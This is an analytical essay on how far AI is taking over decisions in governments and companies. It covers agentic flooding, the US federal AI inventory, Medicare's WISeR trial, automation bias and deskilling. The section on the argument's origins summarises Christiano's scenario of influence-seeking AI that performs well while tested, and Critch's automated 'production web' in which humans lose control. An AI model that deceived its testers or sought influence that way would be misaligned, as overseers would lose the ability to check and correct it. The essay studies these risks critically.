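The table also treats adoption as all or nothing, but an agency could use AI to prepare every file and still have people decide. Mowshowitz points out that the argument also has to assume that people will increasingly let AI systems act without an owner directing them, because those who insist on directing them will lose to those who don't. *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't list this assumption among its claims. The assumption is plausible in fast financial trading but less obvious in a benefits office, which has no competitors.

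### When the public uses AI too

Even an office without competitors may come under pressure from the people it serves. A claimant with a chatbot can produce in minutes a long legal complaint that may take an official hours to read. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) uses the term "agentic flooding" for cases where AI increases the number or complexity of requests enough to seriously strain a service.

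A search of 12 countries, conducted with the help of language models, began with 2,288 services that might be affected. To be included, a case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source that blamed AI for the change. This left 84 cases in 11 countries. Government officials blamed AI in 58 of them, and only outside sources did in the other 26.

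In 87% of the cases, AI's contribution was legally sophisticated text that took little effort to produce, and people usually handled the rest of the process themselves. Requests became longer or more complex in 76 cases, more numerous in 50, and both in 42. Some German social courts reported a 55% rise in caseload in 2025 and attributed it largely to AI-generated claims. Some of the letters they received were more than 4,000 pages long.

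Governments had responded explicitly in 56% of the cases. In 21 cases they brought in AI tools, for example to sort public comments on planning in Britain or to detect fake medical certificates in Brazil. In 14 cases they made applying harder, as when Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from commenting on energy policy. They made small changes to the service itself in 13 cases.

So offices do sometimes respond to AI use with AI tools of their own, but the data don't show them handing over decisions, and nearly all the new tools handle one step of the work. Schmitz and colleagues do not expect flooding to put government operations at severe risk, and they think fees, limits and other obstacles may again become the default response because they are quick to introduce. They also make no causal claims. Only 25 cases have figures for demand over time, and some of the increases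 began before ChatGPT was released in 2022.

Obstacles may not work forever. AI can already get past many of the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, and a cap on the number of complaints doesn't prevent someone from submitting one that is 4,000 pages long. Obstacles also deter poorer and less digitally skilled applicants most. An office that uses them to keep control of its decisions might turn away people who are entitled to help, so a director who cares about those people could have good reason to choose AI instead.

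Flooding also complicates the disempowerment argument, because here AI gives citizens more leverage over the state. German claimants now challenge refusals more often because doing so has become easy, although Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that they win more often.

### How losses could spread

Governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments, so institutions can correct each other. Kulveit and colleagues think those same connections can also spread the damage. Their example is the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence government policy and public attitudes. But many governments later taxed cigarettes heavily and banned advertisements for them, so tobacco is as much an example of slow correction as of spreading harm. The voters, doctors and workers who pushed for that correction were people the state still needed.

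Their stronger point is that solving one problem can create another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. This solves the immediate economic problem, but citizens come to depend on the government for their living just as it stops depending on them for taxes. Their welfare then depends on the government continuing to care what they want. Similarly, if people ask the state to protect them from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they see.

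*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a more specific chain of causes. The paper is theoretical and imagines a world around 2049 in which AI is as capable as people. AI systems that select information to hold people's attention put dramatic events ahead of slow problems. Governments react with quick, visible measures, and human deliberation begins to seem too slow, so they delegate more to AI. Experts on long-term problems leave or move to emergency work, until nobody can challenge the AI's recommendations. By then the AI is also pursuing values that people gave it decades earlier.

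The model behind this chain tracks an institution's capacity to contest AI recommendations:

next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions delegated − 0.09 if the capacity goes unused)

An institution that delegated everything would lose 17% of its capacity each year, and half of it in under four years. Sahoo puts the point of no return at 15 to 20 years, or 8 to 50 years under different assumed rates of decline, and treats its arrival in every case as a sign that the result is robust. But the equation has no term for hiring or training, so capacity can only stay level or fall, and changing the rates can only change the date. The equation also can't produce the recovery that Sahoo reports under a full package of reforms.

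The supporting data are no firmer. Sahoo calculates that US federal spending on prevention and long-term planning fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, after adjusting for inflation, and never recovered from the financial crisis. These figures aren't about AI. They are also inconsistent, because Sahoo gives the 2007 amount as about 86% of all federal spending, which was well over $2 trillion that year. The chain is still worth testing, and Sahoo suggests doing so by, for example, recording how long experts stay in prevention jobs and how often officials challenge AI recommendations.

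### Where the argument came from

*Gradual Disempowerment* draws on several earlier accounts. Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019) starts from the difference between goals people can measure and goals they can't. Machine learning is very good at reducing the number of reported crimes, for example, but much less useful for making people safe. A police force that relied on it might suppress complaints. At first people would notice and choose a better measure. Eventually the system would be too complicated for them to fix, and they would give that job to AI too, along with another measure to optimize.

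Christiano also worried that training could produce AI systems that seek influence, since such systems would have reason to perform well while people were testing them. He imagined leaders discovering one day that they had authority on paper but no control, as when a general gives an order and nothing happens. He thought both dangers would follow from a failure to align AI, but Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose influence even if each AI system did what its developers intended.

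In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch shifts attention from AI systems to the competition between their users. His main story describes a "production web" of companies that automate their management, trade mostly with one another and eventually run without people. He retells it twice, once with engineers automating their jobs before managers do, and once with banks and regulators trying to keep up. In the last version, countries with loose rules attract the companies and boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind.

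All the versions end the same way because competition rewards whoever automates next. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, who will get there even if one of them wanders off for a while. He added a reason to doubt that aligning or shutting down one company's AI would be enough. But he wrote all the endings himself, so their similarity isn't evidence that real countries would behave this way.

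Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, described an "accumulative" kind of risk, in which many smaller harms could wear down a society's resilience until some event triggers a collapse. In the paper's example, set in 2040, manipulation, hacked household devices, mass surveillance and unemployment have each done damage that a healthier society might have absorbed. The process resembles failures spreading through a power grid, where the loss of one station can overload the next.

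Kulveit and colleagues cite this work but describe a different ending, in which nothing has to collapse and the economy may keep growing without serving people. That ending would be harder to notice than the collapse Kasirzadeh describes. A collapse would be easier to recognize afterwards, but the prediction is also difficult to test beforehand because Kasirzadeh does not specify how much damage a society can take.

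### Would the loss be permanent?

Some of these works assume from the start that the loss is permanent. Kasirzadeh includes "unrecoverable collapse" in the definition of accumulative risk, and Sahoo's equation rules out recovery. Kulveit and colleagues instead give a reason why the loss could be "effectively irreversible". They argue that past regimes that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed because they relied on people, and that a state that didn't rely on people could carry on. They think people can still intervene, but that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

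The argument that the loss of control would be permanent applies only near the end of the process. If a state had automated its army, police, power stations and farms, it might keep running almost as before even if all its citizens stopped cooperating. A state that has automated only its benefits offices still needs nurses, soldiers and electricians, who can go on strike. Replacing people almost completely, including in the use of force, may make the loss of control permanent, but people can undo the earlier steps if they are willing to pay for it.

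Critch suggests why they might not be willing. In his story, governments can't shut down the automated companies without fighting a civil war against both the companies and the people who depend on them to survive. A benefits office would face a smaller version of this problem if it wanted to shut down its AI, because its claimants need their money next week.

How hard it is to go back also depends on what everyone else has done. The benefits office that needed about fifty trained caseworkers could borrow some from its neighbours if they still decided claims by hand. If each trained caseworker could train two more every year, their number would triple annually, and a country that had kept just 1% of them could rebuild the whole workforce in under five years. If it had kept none, it would have to relearn the job from old manuals and files.

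## How far is AI already part of decisions in governments and companies?

Whether any government is heading for that position depends on what its AI systems do today. Official figures are a poor guide because they mostly count "use cases", which can be anything from a translation tool to a system that helps decide which prisoners go into high-security confinement. To judge who has effective control, one has to know what each system decides and who can overrule it.

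The word "AI" is also too broad to help much. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, sort the systems that researchers call AI into five types. Hand-coded systems, like the Dutch student-grant computers, follow rules that people wrote. Glass-box and black-box systems learn their rules from data, but people can read only the glass-box rules. General-purpose systems, such as language models, handle many tasks, and agentic systems can also take actions. Even a rule that anyone can read may do unintended harm. For example, a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone out of work for more than six months may exclude women on maternity leave.

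### The US federal inventory

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, released the US government's 2025 AI inventory on 14 April 2026. It lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up 105% from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). But CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates* (2026) gives the 2024 total as 2,133, from 41 agencies, which would make the increase 69%. FedScoop also puts the increase at nearly 70%. Some of the growth may come from more agencies reporting.

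Agencies have deployed or are piloting only about half of these 3,611 uses. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the number at 1,818. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an outside tally of the government's data file, counts 1,479 uses that agencies had not yet deployed and 314 that they had retired. That leaves 1,818, which matches the first count, although AI Analytics labels only 1,480 of these as deployed or piloted.

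Much of the list has little to do with decisions about people. Science, office administration and IT account for 1,576 entries, while benefits processing accounts for 56. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) finds that adoption is concentrated in a few large agencies, and that the five with the longest lists account for 52% of all entries. The AI Establishment scenario needs many institutions that depend on each other, so this concentration counts slightly against it for now.

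The inventory is also incomplete because the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies don't have to report, and other agencies can omit national security uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) calls it "impracticable" to list every use of ordinary commercial software, so agencies need only certify that such uses exist, unless they are high-impact. The inventory may therefore miss an official's use of a chatbot to draft a memo to the minister, even though the Ming secretaries gained their influence through drafting.

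Agencies labelled 445 uses "high-impact", which under the government's rules means that the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The Department of Veterans Affairs gave the label to 215 of its 367 uses, while the Department of Health and Human Services, which runs Medicare, gave it to 2 of its 447. The two departments probably interpret the label differently, which would make it an unreliable guide to where power is moving to AI.

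Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, also find the label inconsistent and describe several uses that don't carry it. One system scans grant applications for conflicts with the administration's policies. Another, still in development, would listen to calls to the veterans' crisis line and assess the caller's risk of suicide. The Department of Energy is testing AI that could respond to a nuclear safety incident without waiting for a person. Sanders and Schneier say the list represents a transfer of decisions to machines "on a massive scale", but the list doesn't establish a transfer that large, because most descriptions are one sentence long and many of the systems don't yet operate. They concede that any of these programmes could be run responsibly, and that prisons have used statistics to classify inmates for decades.

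The gaps are worst on who can overrule the AI. Of the 445 high-impact systems, agencies report a working "human failsafe" for 37, a failsafe in progress for another 81, and an established way to appeal for 16. For 317 systems, or 71%, they say nothing about either safeguard. As AI Analytics points out, a blank answer doesn't mean there is no safeguard, and some of these systems may have excellent human oversight. But an outsider can't tell which ones do from the government's records.

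The 314 retired uses are more encouraging, since governments that switch systems off have kept some control over them. However, it is easy to retire a pilot that nobody relied on, such as the State Department's project to forecast mass killings of civilians, which no one's benefits depended on. A harder test began when the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using software from the AI company Anthropic, whose Claude models appeared in 25 listed uses. If agencies can drop Claude without much trouble, they aren't locked in to Anthropic, but they may still be locked in to AI, because most would probably replace Claude with another model.

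### A million hours of work

The General Services Administration (GSA) manages buildings, purchasing and shared services for other agencies. It aims to save one million hours of staff time through a plan called "Eliminate, Optimize and Automate", according to Washington Technology's *GSA No. 2 talks ‘million hours challenge,’ scaling agency AI efforts* (2026). A full-time federal employee works about 2,080 hours a year, so if the goal is annual, it equals the work of about 480 people.

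AI accounts for less of the time saved at GSA than the publicity suggests. FEDmanager's *GSA Reports Massive Jump in AI Use* attributes about 400,000 of the first 900,000 hours saved to automation and 500,000 to employees pointing out processes that the agency could improve. Eliminating a form, for example, saves time without giving software power over anyone. According to the same report, 70% of GSA's staff now use AI regularly, up from 15% at the start of the administration.

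Nextgov's *GSA's AI adoption is driving significant time savings, officials say* (2026) reports that the US General Services Administration (GSA) is targeting "rote" work with AI, and the known examples are modest. Global Government Forum's *US General Services Administration sets out AI ambitions for 2026* (2026) reports that in January GSA was testing chatbots that answer common questions about federal programmes, and using AI to help draft market research summaries. But if a summary omits a small supplier, an official buying software may never consider that supplier, and the agency's records will show only the time saved.

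### Medicare pays companies to screen treatment

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people and some disabled people, is the clearest case of decisions moving from doctors to companies that use AI. Traditional Medicare rarely makes doctors ask permission before treating someone. Since 1 January 2026, a trial called WISeR has introduced such checks in six states for more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections in the spine. Private companies review the requests with the help of AI. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, plans to continue the trial until the end of 2031. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, reports that officials expect the checks to reduce fraud and contain costs, while doctors and patients call the trial "horrendous".

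A doctor can ask the company for approval first, or treat the patient and let the company review the claim before Medicare pays. Other contractors still process the claim, but they must follow the company's finding. *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal opinion from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), concludes that the programme "effectively transfers decision-making authority" from those contractors to the companies.

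That authority goes to companies that employ clinicians, and the rules limit what the software can do by itself. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) requires a clinician to review a request and confirm that it doesn't meet Medicare's criteria before a company refuses it. The guide calls for companies to use both technology and clinicians to process requests, but it doesn't require a clinician to confirm an advance approval. Refusals are therefore at the third degree of delegation, where AI recommends, while software might grant approvals alone. This is sensible if wrong refusals do more harm than wrong approvals, but patients then depend on how carefully the clinician reads the file.

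The companies have a financial incentive to refuse requests. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company earns a share of what Medicare would have spent on the treatment it refuses, adjusted for the company's accuracy and speed, and earns nothing for an approval. To counter this incentive, CMS lets doctors resubmit a refused request as often as they like, and the company has to review it again at its own expense. If the doctor wins on resubmission or appeal, the company loses its payment.

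How well this works depends on how many doctors resubmit. As an invented example, suppose a company earns $100 for each refusal that stands and spends $30 reviewing each resubmission. If it wrongly refuses 100 requests, and half the doctors resubmit once and win, it earns $5,000 on the other half and spends $1,500 on the extra reviews. It would lose money on the wrong refusals only if at least 77 of the 100 doctors resubmitted. CMS also audits the companies and can reduce their pay or remove them. Those penalties would lower the break-even number, but only if the audits find the mistakes.

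The start was chaotic. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages of records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained by suing the government. Cohen says they show widespread delays and denials, along with reports of harm to patients. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that later releases included letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies between January and March. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three. Arizona's company had sent no decision letters. CMS questioned "denial patterns" at Washington's company and threatened to withhold payments from Ohio's. Two of the companies replied, mostly blaming a rushed launch.

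Patients waited longer as a result. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that used to be completed in about two. But Hanson notes that the letters don't establish that anyone lost care they needed. The 5,944 denials in the headline of *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) don't establish it either, because the count doesn't separate wrong denials from correct ones. Most of the documented failures involve missing letters and broken websites, which CMS noticed within weeks, but a mistaken refusal that seemed plausible would be much harder to notice.

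The prior authorization programme seems to reduce treatment. In *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, Levin-Scherz (2026) summarizes Neprash and Barnett's study of its first six months.

| Services | Change in the six WISeR states | Change in other states |
|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections in the spine | −7% | +14% |
| Other services in the programme | −22% | −4% |
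| Services CMS planned to include but didn't | −2% | +5% |

If doctors in those six states had been cutting back for some other reason, the services in the last row should have fallen sharply too, and they didn't. The effect weakened in the second quarter. The study can't show whether the missing treatments were wasteful. It also can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of having to ask permission, because human reviewers with the same financial incentive might have cut treatment just as much.

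People in government designed that incentive and can still remove it. GAO found that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before it took effect. In June, a House committee approved a ban on funding it, but the bill stalled. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering a repeal. The temporary law now funding it expires on 11 December 2026, which gives Congress another chance to end the programme.

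### What is known about Britain

The evidence from Britain concerns more senior decisions but is much weaker. Dunn reports that an act of parliament contains text from a language model. He cites unnamed officials and doesn't identify the act, so nobody else can check whether the model wrote a whole clause or rearranged a sentence. If he is right, this is an example of the second degree, since ministers and members of both Houses could still have changed the words.

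Simon Case, Britain's most senior civil servant until late 2024, asked Dunn on the record why anyone would resist a technology that could save so much time by writing legislation. The linguist Emily Bender gave a reason: "Writing is thinking." Someone who drafts a law by hand has to consider each word, and a court case decades later may depend on one of them. The caseworkers in the hypothetical benefits office lost the same kind of practice when software began writing their letters.

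Dunn also writes that AI analysed departments' funding requests in the June 2025 Spending Review, which set their budgets for several years. He gives no source and doesn't explain what the analysis did. If the software only sorted the requests by topic, it would have had little influence, but ranking them by value for money would have come close to recommending which departments should lose out. Dunn concludes that foreign software "helps decide" how much Britain spends on schools and hospitals, but he hasn't shown that it did more than process paperwork.

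His figure of £476 million is firmer, though it is his own count. It covers government contracts for AI-related consultancy, mostly since 2022. Because this money pays for advice about AI, the figure shows how interested the government is in AI but very little about which decisions AI makes.

Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who advised two prime ministers on AI, said that government had no "holes" that AI could conveniently fill, and that the promised savings would require "ripping up" and "rebuilding" parts of the state. Ministers hope for very large savings, and Peter Kyle, as technology secretary, spoke of a "£45bn jackpot". If Clifford is right, they can't get most of that money by giving officials a chatbot. They would have to embed AI by reorganizing work so that it depends on the software, which would also make the software harder to remove.

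### Legislatures and courts

In 2023, the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed the first law written entirely by AI, an ordinance about stolen water meters, according to *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*. A councillor had asked ChatGPT to write it and told his colleagues only after they had approved it. They treated it like any other proposal and could have amended or rejected it. This suggests that a legislature can keep control over a law drafted by AI, at least when the text is short and every councillor understands the subject, though a 300-page finance bill would be a better test.

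Other legislatures use AI to manage their paperwork. Within a year of the Brazilian law, the French government had built a model to help parliament deal with amendments. By the end of 2024, 20% of legislative staff in US states reported using AI, and another 40% were considering it. These figures don't distinguish between using AI to check grammar and asking it which bills deserve a hearing.

Written questions to ministers in Britain's parliament doubled in 2025, and Commons clerks blamed members' use of AI, according to The Spectator Australia's *Parliament’s artificial scrutiny* (2026). Questions to the health department rose by 97%. Parliament has now introduced its own AI tool to deal with members who rely on AI too heavily. Written questions are one of the main ways members find out what the government is doing. If officials start using AI to answer them too, a member could submit a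 question without thinking about it and receive an answer that no minister has read.

In 2023 a judge in Colombia became the first to say publicly that he had used AI to help make a ruling. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, began asking language models what words in a law ordinarily mean. He used the answers as a second opinion, which places this use at the first degree. In 2025 an appeals court in Washington, DC, used ChatGPT to help interpret what counts as common knowledge. Judges may have no duty to disclose such use, so the known cases are probably a small share of the total.

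*Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* accepts that individual judges may choose such tools for themselves, but raises a concern about one company's product spreading through the whole judiciary, even if every judge remains free to ignore its answers. An appeal works because a different judge looks at the case afresh. If both judges ask the same model what a disputed word means, the second judge may repeat the first one's interpretation.

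### The United Arab Emirates and Albania

The most famous examples of AI in government come from official announcements. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the United Arab Emirates would use AI to write laws in a "world first". British officials joked to Dunn that they had got there first, and Porto Alegre had also already used AI to write a law. The Emirati plan was more ambitious in that the government also wanted AI to suggest changes to existing laws, which would put it at the third degree. Choosing which laws come up for revision is a real power, even though the country's rulers still decide what to enact. We can't tell from the plan how many suggestions they have accepted, or whether they have rejected any.

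In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement and promised that it would end corruption in government contracts. Until then, Diella had been an assistant on a government website. Formal authority stayed with a person, because the president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister.

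Diella's title is therefore almost no evidence of its power, which depends on whether it scores the bids for government contracts and whether an official can award a contract to a bidder with a lower score. A procurement system with that power in an ordinary ministry, without a name or face, would be a better example of an AI Establishment than a cabinet minister under close public scrutiny.

### Companies

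Private insurers in the United States widely use algorithms to review, approve and deny claims, including in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. CMS cites those insurers' experience with AI as a reason for starting WISeR, and it looked for companies that had already done such work for them. The method spread from companies to the state because officials thought it had worked. A reader commenting on *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* objects that insurers were denying care long before AI, and that the real question is where to set the limit on cost. That is a fair point about who sets the policy, but it leaves open who can check whether the software follows that policy in each case.

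Lenders have relied on automated credit scores for decades. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a person who was refused a loan after Schufa, a German credit agency, gave the bank a score. Schufa argued that it only provided information and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied on it heavily, even if a person there officially made the final decision.

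Large numbers in hiring can mislead in the same way as counts of use cases. Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications, is defending a lawsuit in California that accuses its screening tools of discriminating against older applicants. It told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period in question. That figure includes every rejection recorded in the system, whether a recruiter read the application or an automated filter removed it. Workday says its customers make the decisions, but checking this would require knowing how many of those applications a person opened.

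Media organizations mostly use AI to draft text. Dunn reports that the BBC uses it to redraft articles, and Newsweek discloses that its staff used an AI assistant to produce Hanson's article on Medicare. Editors can still change this text, and readers can compare it with other coverage.

AI companies often describe their own adoption by the share of code that AI writes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. The share has grown a great deal since, but even code written entirely by AI stays at the second degree as long as engineers read it and can reject it. They lose effective control when code arrives faster than they can understand it, as the caseworkers did with four and a half minutes for each file. This loss of control is more serious than in most offices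 when the AI is helping to build the next AI system, because a mistake that engineers miss could affect every agency that later uses that system.

### Where AI decides alone and where it only drafts

The table sorts the better-described government systems by degree of delegation. The degree is an estimate where the description is vague. "2025 list" means the system appears in the US federal inventory for that year.

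| What the AI does | Institution | Degree | Who can overrule it | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests what a word in a law means | US federal appeals court | 1, informs | The judge, then higher courts | 2024 | *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* |
| Flags grant applications | US health department | 1, informs | Not stated | 2025 list | Sanders and Schneier |
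| Analyses spending requests | UK government | 1, possibly 3 | Ministers | June 2025 | Dunn, no source given |
| Writes text for an act | UK government | 2, drafts | Ministers and Parliament | By April 2025 | Dunn, unnamed officials |
| Writes a city ordinance | Porto Alegre council | 2, drafts | Councillors | 2023 | *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* |
| Helps draft market research summaries | GSA | 2, drafts | Staff | January 2026 | Global Government Forum |
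| Rates new prisoners' risk of misconduct | US Bureau of Prisons | 3 or higher, in development | Not stated | 2025 list | Sanders and Schneier |
| Helps refuse treatment requests | WISeR companies | 3, recommends | A clinician, then an appeal | Since January 2026 | CMS |
| Helps approve treatment requests | WISeR companies | 3 to 5 | The company's clinicians | Since January 2026 | CMS |
| Answers common questions | GSA | 5, in testing | Not stated | January 2026 | Global Government Forum |
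| Acts on unusual behaviour it detects | US veterans' department | 4 or 5, judging by its name | Not stated | 2025 list | Government Executive |
| Responds to reactor incidents | US energy department | 5, in testing | Not stated | 2025 list | Sanders and Schneier |

AI comes closest to deciding alone where speed matters or where a mistake is unlikely to provoke a complaint. A reactor could become dangerous before an operator has finished reading an alert, and a doctor whose request is approved has no reason to object. Nearer the top of government, AI provides information and drafts documents. Any power it may have gained over ministers and judges has come through that material, since none of these systems can sign anything.

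The table is weakest on the decisions that matter most to poor people. US state agencies use AI for food aid, Medicaid (health insurance for people on low incomes) and disability payments. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) says such systems "now make decisions" that can affect tens of millions of people. That figure includes automated systems that have been in use for many years, and it doesn't distinguish between a program that calculates a payment and one that stops it without anyone's approval.

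Hand-coded software can also make decisions with almost no involvement from officials, as it did for Dutch student grants and speeding fines. An agency that replaced such a system with a language model would delegate no more than before, so it might see no need for a new debate about who decides, even though the new system would be much harder to explain.

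## Do people who review AI decisions catch the mistakes?

Officials can overrule many of these systems, and agencies usually cite this as proof that a human still decides. But that power means little if officials approve whatever the system recommends. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It can lead a reviewer to act on a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it.

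Reviewers can also reject correct advice, which is called algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own wrong judgment.

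Reviewers who are too averse to AI decisions can add more mistakes than they correct. Suppose an AI system gets 95 of 100 decisions right. A reviewer who corrects four of the five mistakes but overturns five of the right decisions leaves six wrong decisions instead of five.

### Experiments with bad advice

Ben Green surveyed the early evidence in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and concluded that people mostly can't oversee algorithms reliably. He argued that rules requiring human oversight therefore give governments a false sense of security about adopting algorithms, and make it easier for suppliers and policymakers to avoid responsibility when an algorithm hurts someone.

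Later experiments gave more mixed results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) showed Dutch participants a prediction of a teacher's performance alongside other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants got the prediction from an algorithm and others from a human expert. They found no automation bias in this experiment or in a second one. But in the second experiment, participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that faces negative stereotypes. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

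Even reviewers who show no automation bias, trusting an algorithm no more than they trust an expert, may miss the mistakes of both. If reviewers are quicker to accept mistakes that fit a stereotype, human review will protect some groups less than others.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the shape of its wings and tail, which they had seven or ten seconds to look at. After they answered, an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" gave a recommendation, and they could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had attended university and had done the same task in 2022. Apart from the practice scores, the table covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants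 could check the answer for themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Rounds in which they switched to a wrong answer from the AI | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rounds in which the AI was right and they didn't switch | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The last row probably overstates algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer, and the number of rounds suggests that they included people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it.

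The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is better supported, because it remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. Military training may be the reason, but the two groups took part three years apart and the study can't isolate the cause. The cadets also considered how reliable the adviser was likely to be. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described it as thoroughly tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The public responded almost the same way to both descriptions.

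So trained people can resist most wrong advice, at least when they form their own view first, can see the evidence and lose nothing by disagreeing. The caseworkers in the hypothetical benefits office had none of these advantages by year five. The experiment also couldn't test whether people notice what a system fails to flag, because participants could change their answers only after receiving advice.

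A reliable system may be harder to review than an erratic one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The cadets' adviser gave only a short verdict, whereas a language model can give a page of fluent reasons. Those reasons might help a reviewer find the flaw, but according to other research that Kahn and colleagues cite, simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

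### Twice as much code to review

Software companies are a good place to see how professionals review the work of language models, because they keep a record of every review. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their output within a year with the help of AI, measured by the number of "pull requests" (proposed changes to the code) each engineer completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

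By the end, each active developer was proposing 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of the changes as AI-written. The total number of changes had roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them had grown by only 50%.

| Share of changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
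| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

In early 2025, about 11% of changes had no human review. By April 2026, there were 3.1 times as many changes, and about 32% had no human review. Engineers commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, but the total grew faster, so the share they commented on fell from about 39% to 21%.

Despite this, the share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. It even fell slightly.

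The simplest explanation is that the work was sound. The AI tools may have written good code, and the automated reviewers may have caught many of the remaining faults. Customers also tend to notice broken software whether or not an engineer read it first. A study by He and colleagues offers some further support. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix in the same part of the code than a new feature.

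But developers only revert a change if somebody notices a problem. The revert rate can therefore hold steady while the share of faulty changes grows, as can happen with an audit by people who have lost their skill. The rate also wouldn't reflect code that works today but that nobody will understand well enough to change in three years. He and colleagues see their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out slower damage.

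Automation bias, or trusting AI's work too much, doesn't seem to explain the thinner reviews. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, the AI-written ones got about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to approval. Reviews got thinner because engineers had too much to read and the company increasingly let changes bypass them.

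### Do reviewers lose their skill?

A reviewer who no longer does the work may forget how to judge it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software marks possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues in which doctors' detection rate fell by six percentage points, or about a fifth. This result matches the fall that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives as 6%.

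Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before four Polish centres introduced the software with those done without it in the three months after. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) ran a trial at three Norwegian clinics between November 2021 and June 2025 and found no lasting loss of skill (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*).

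| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Examinations | 1,443, all without AI | 5,013, including 1,739 with AI |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| When doctors worked without AI again | While still using it for other patients | After the clinics had removed it |
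| Experienced doctors' unaided detection rate | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | 28.3% before, 27.2% after |

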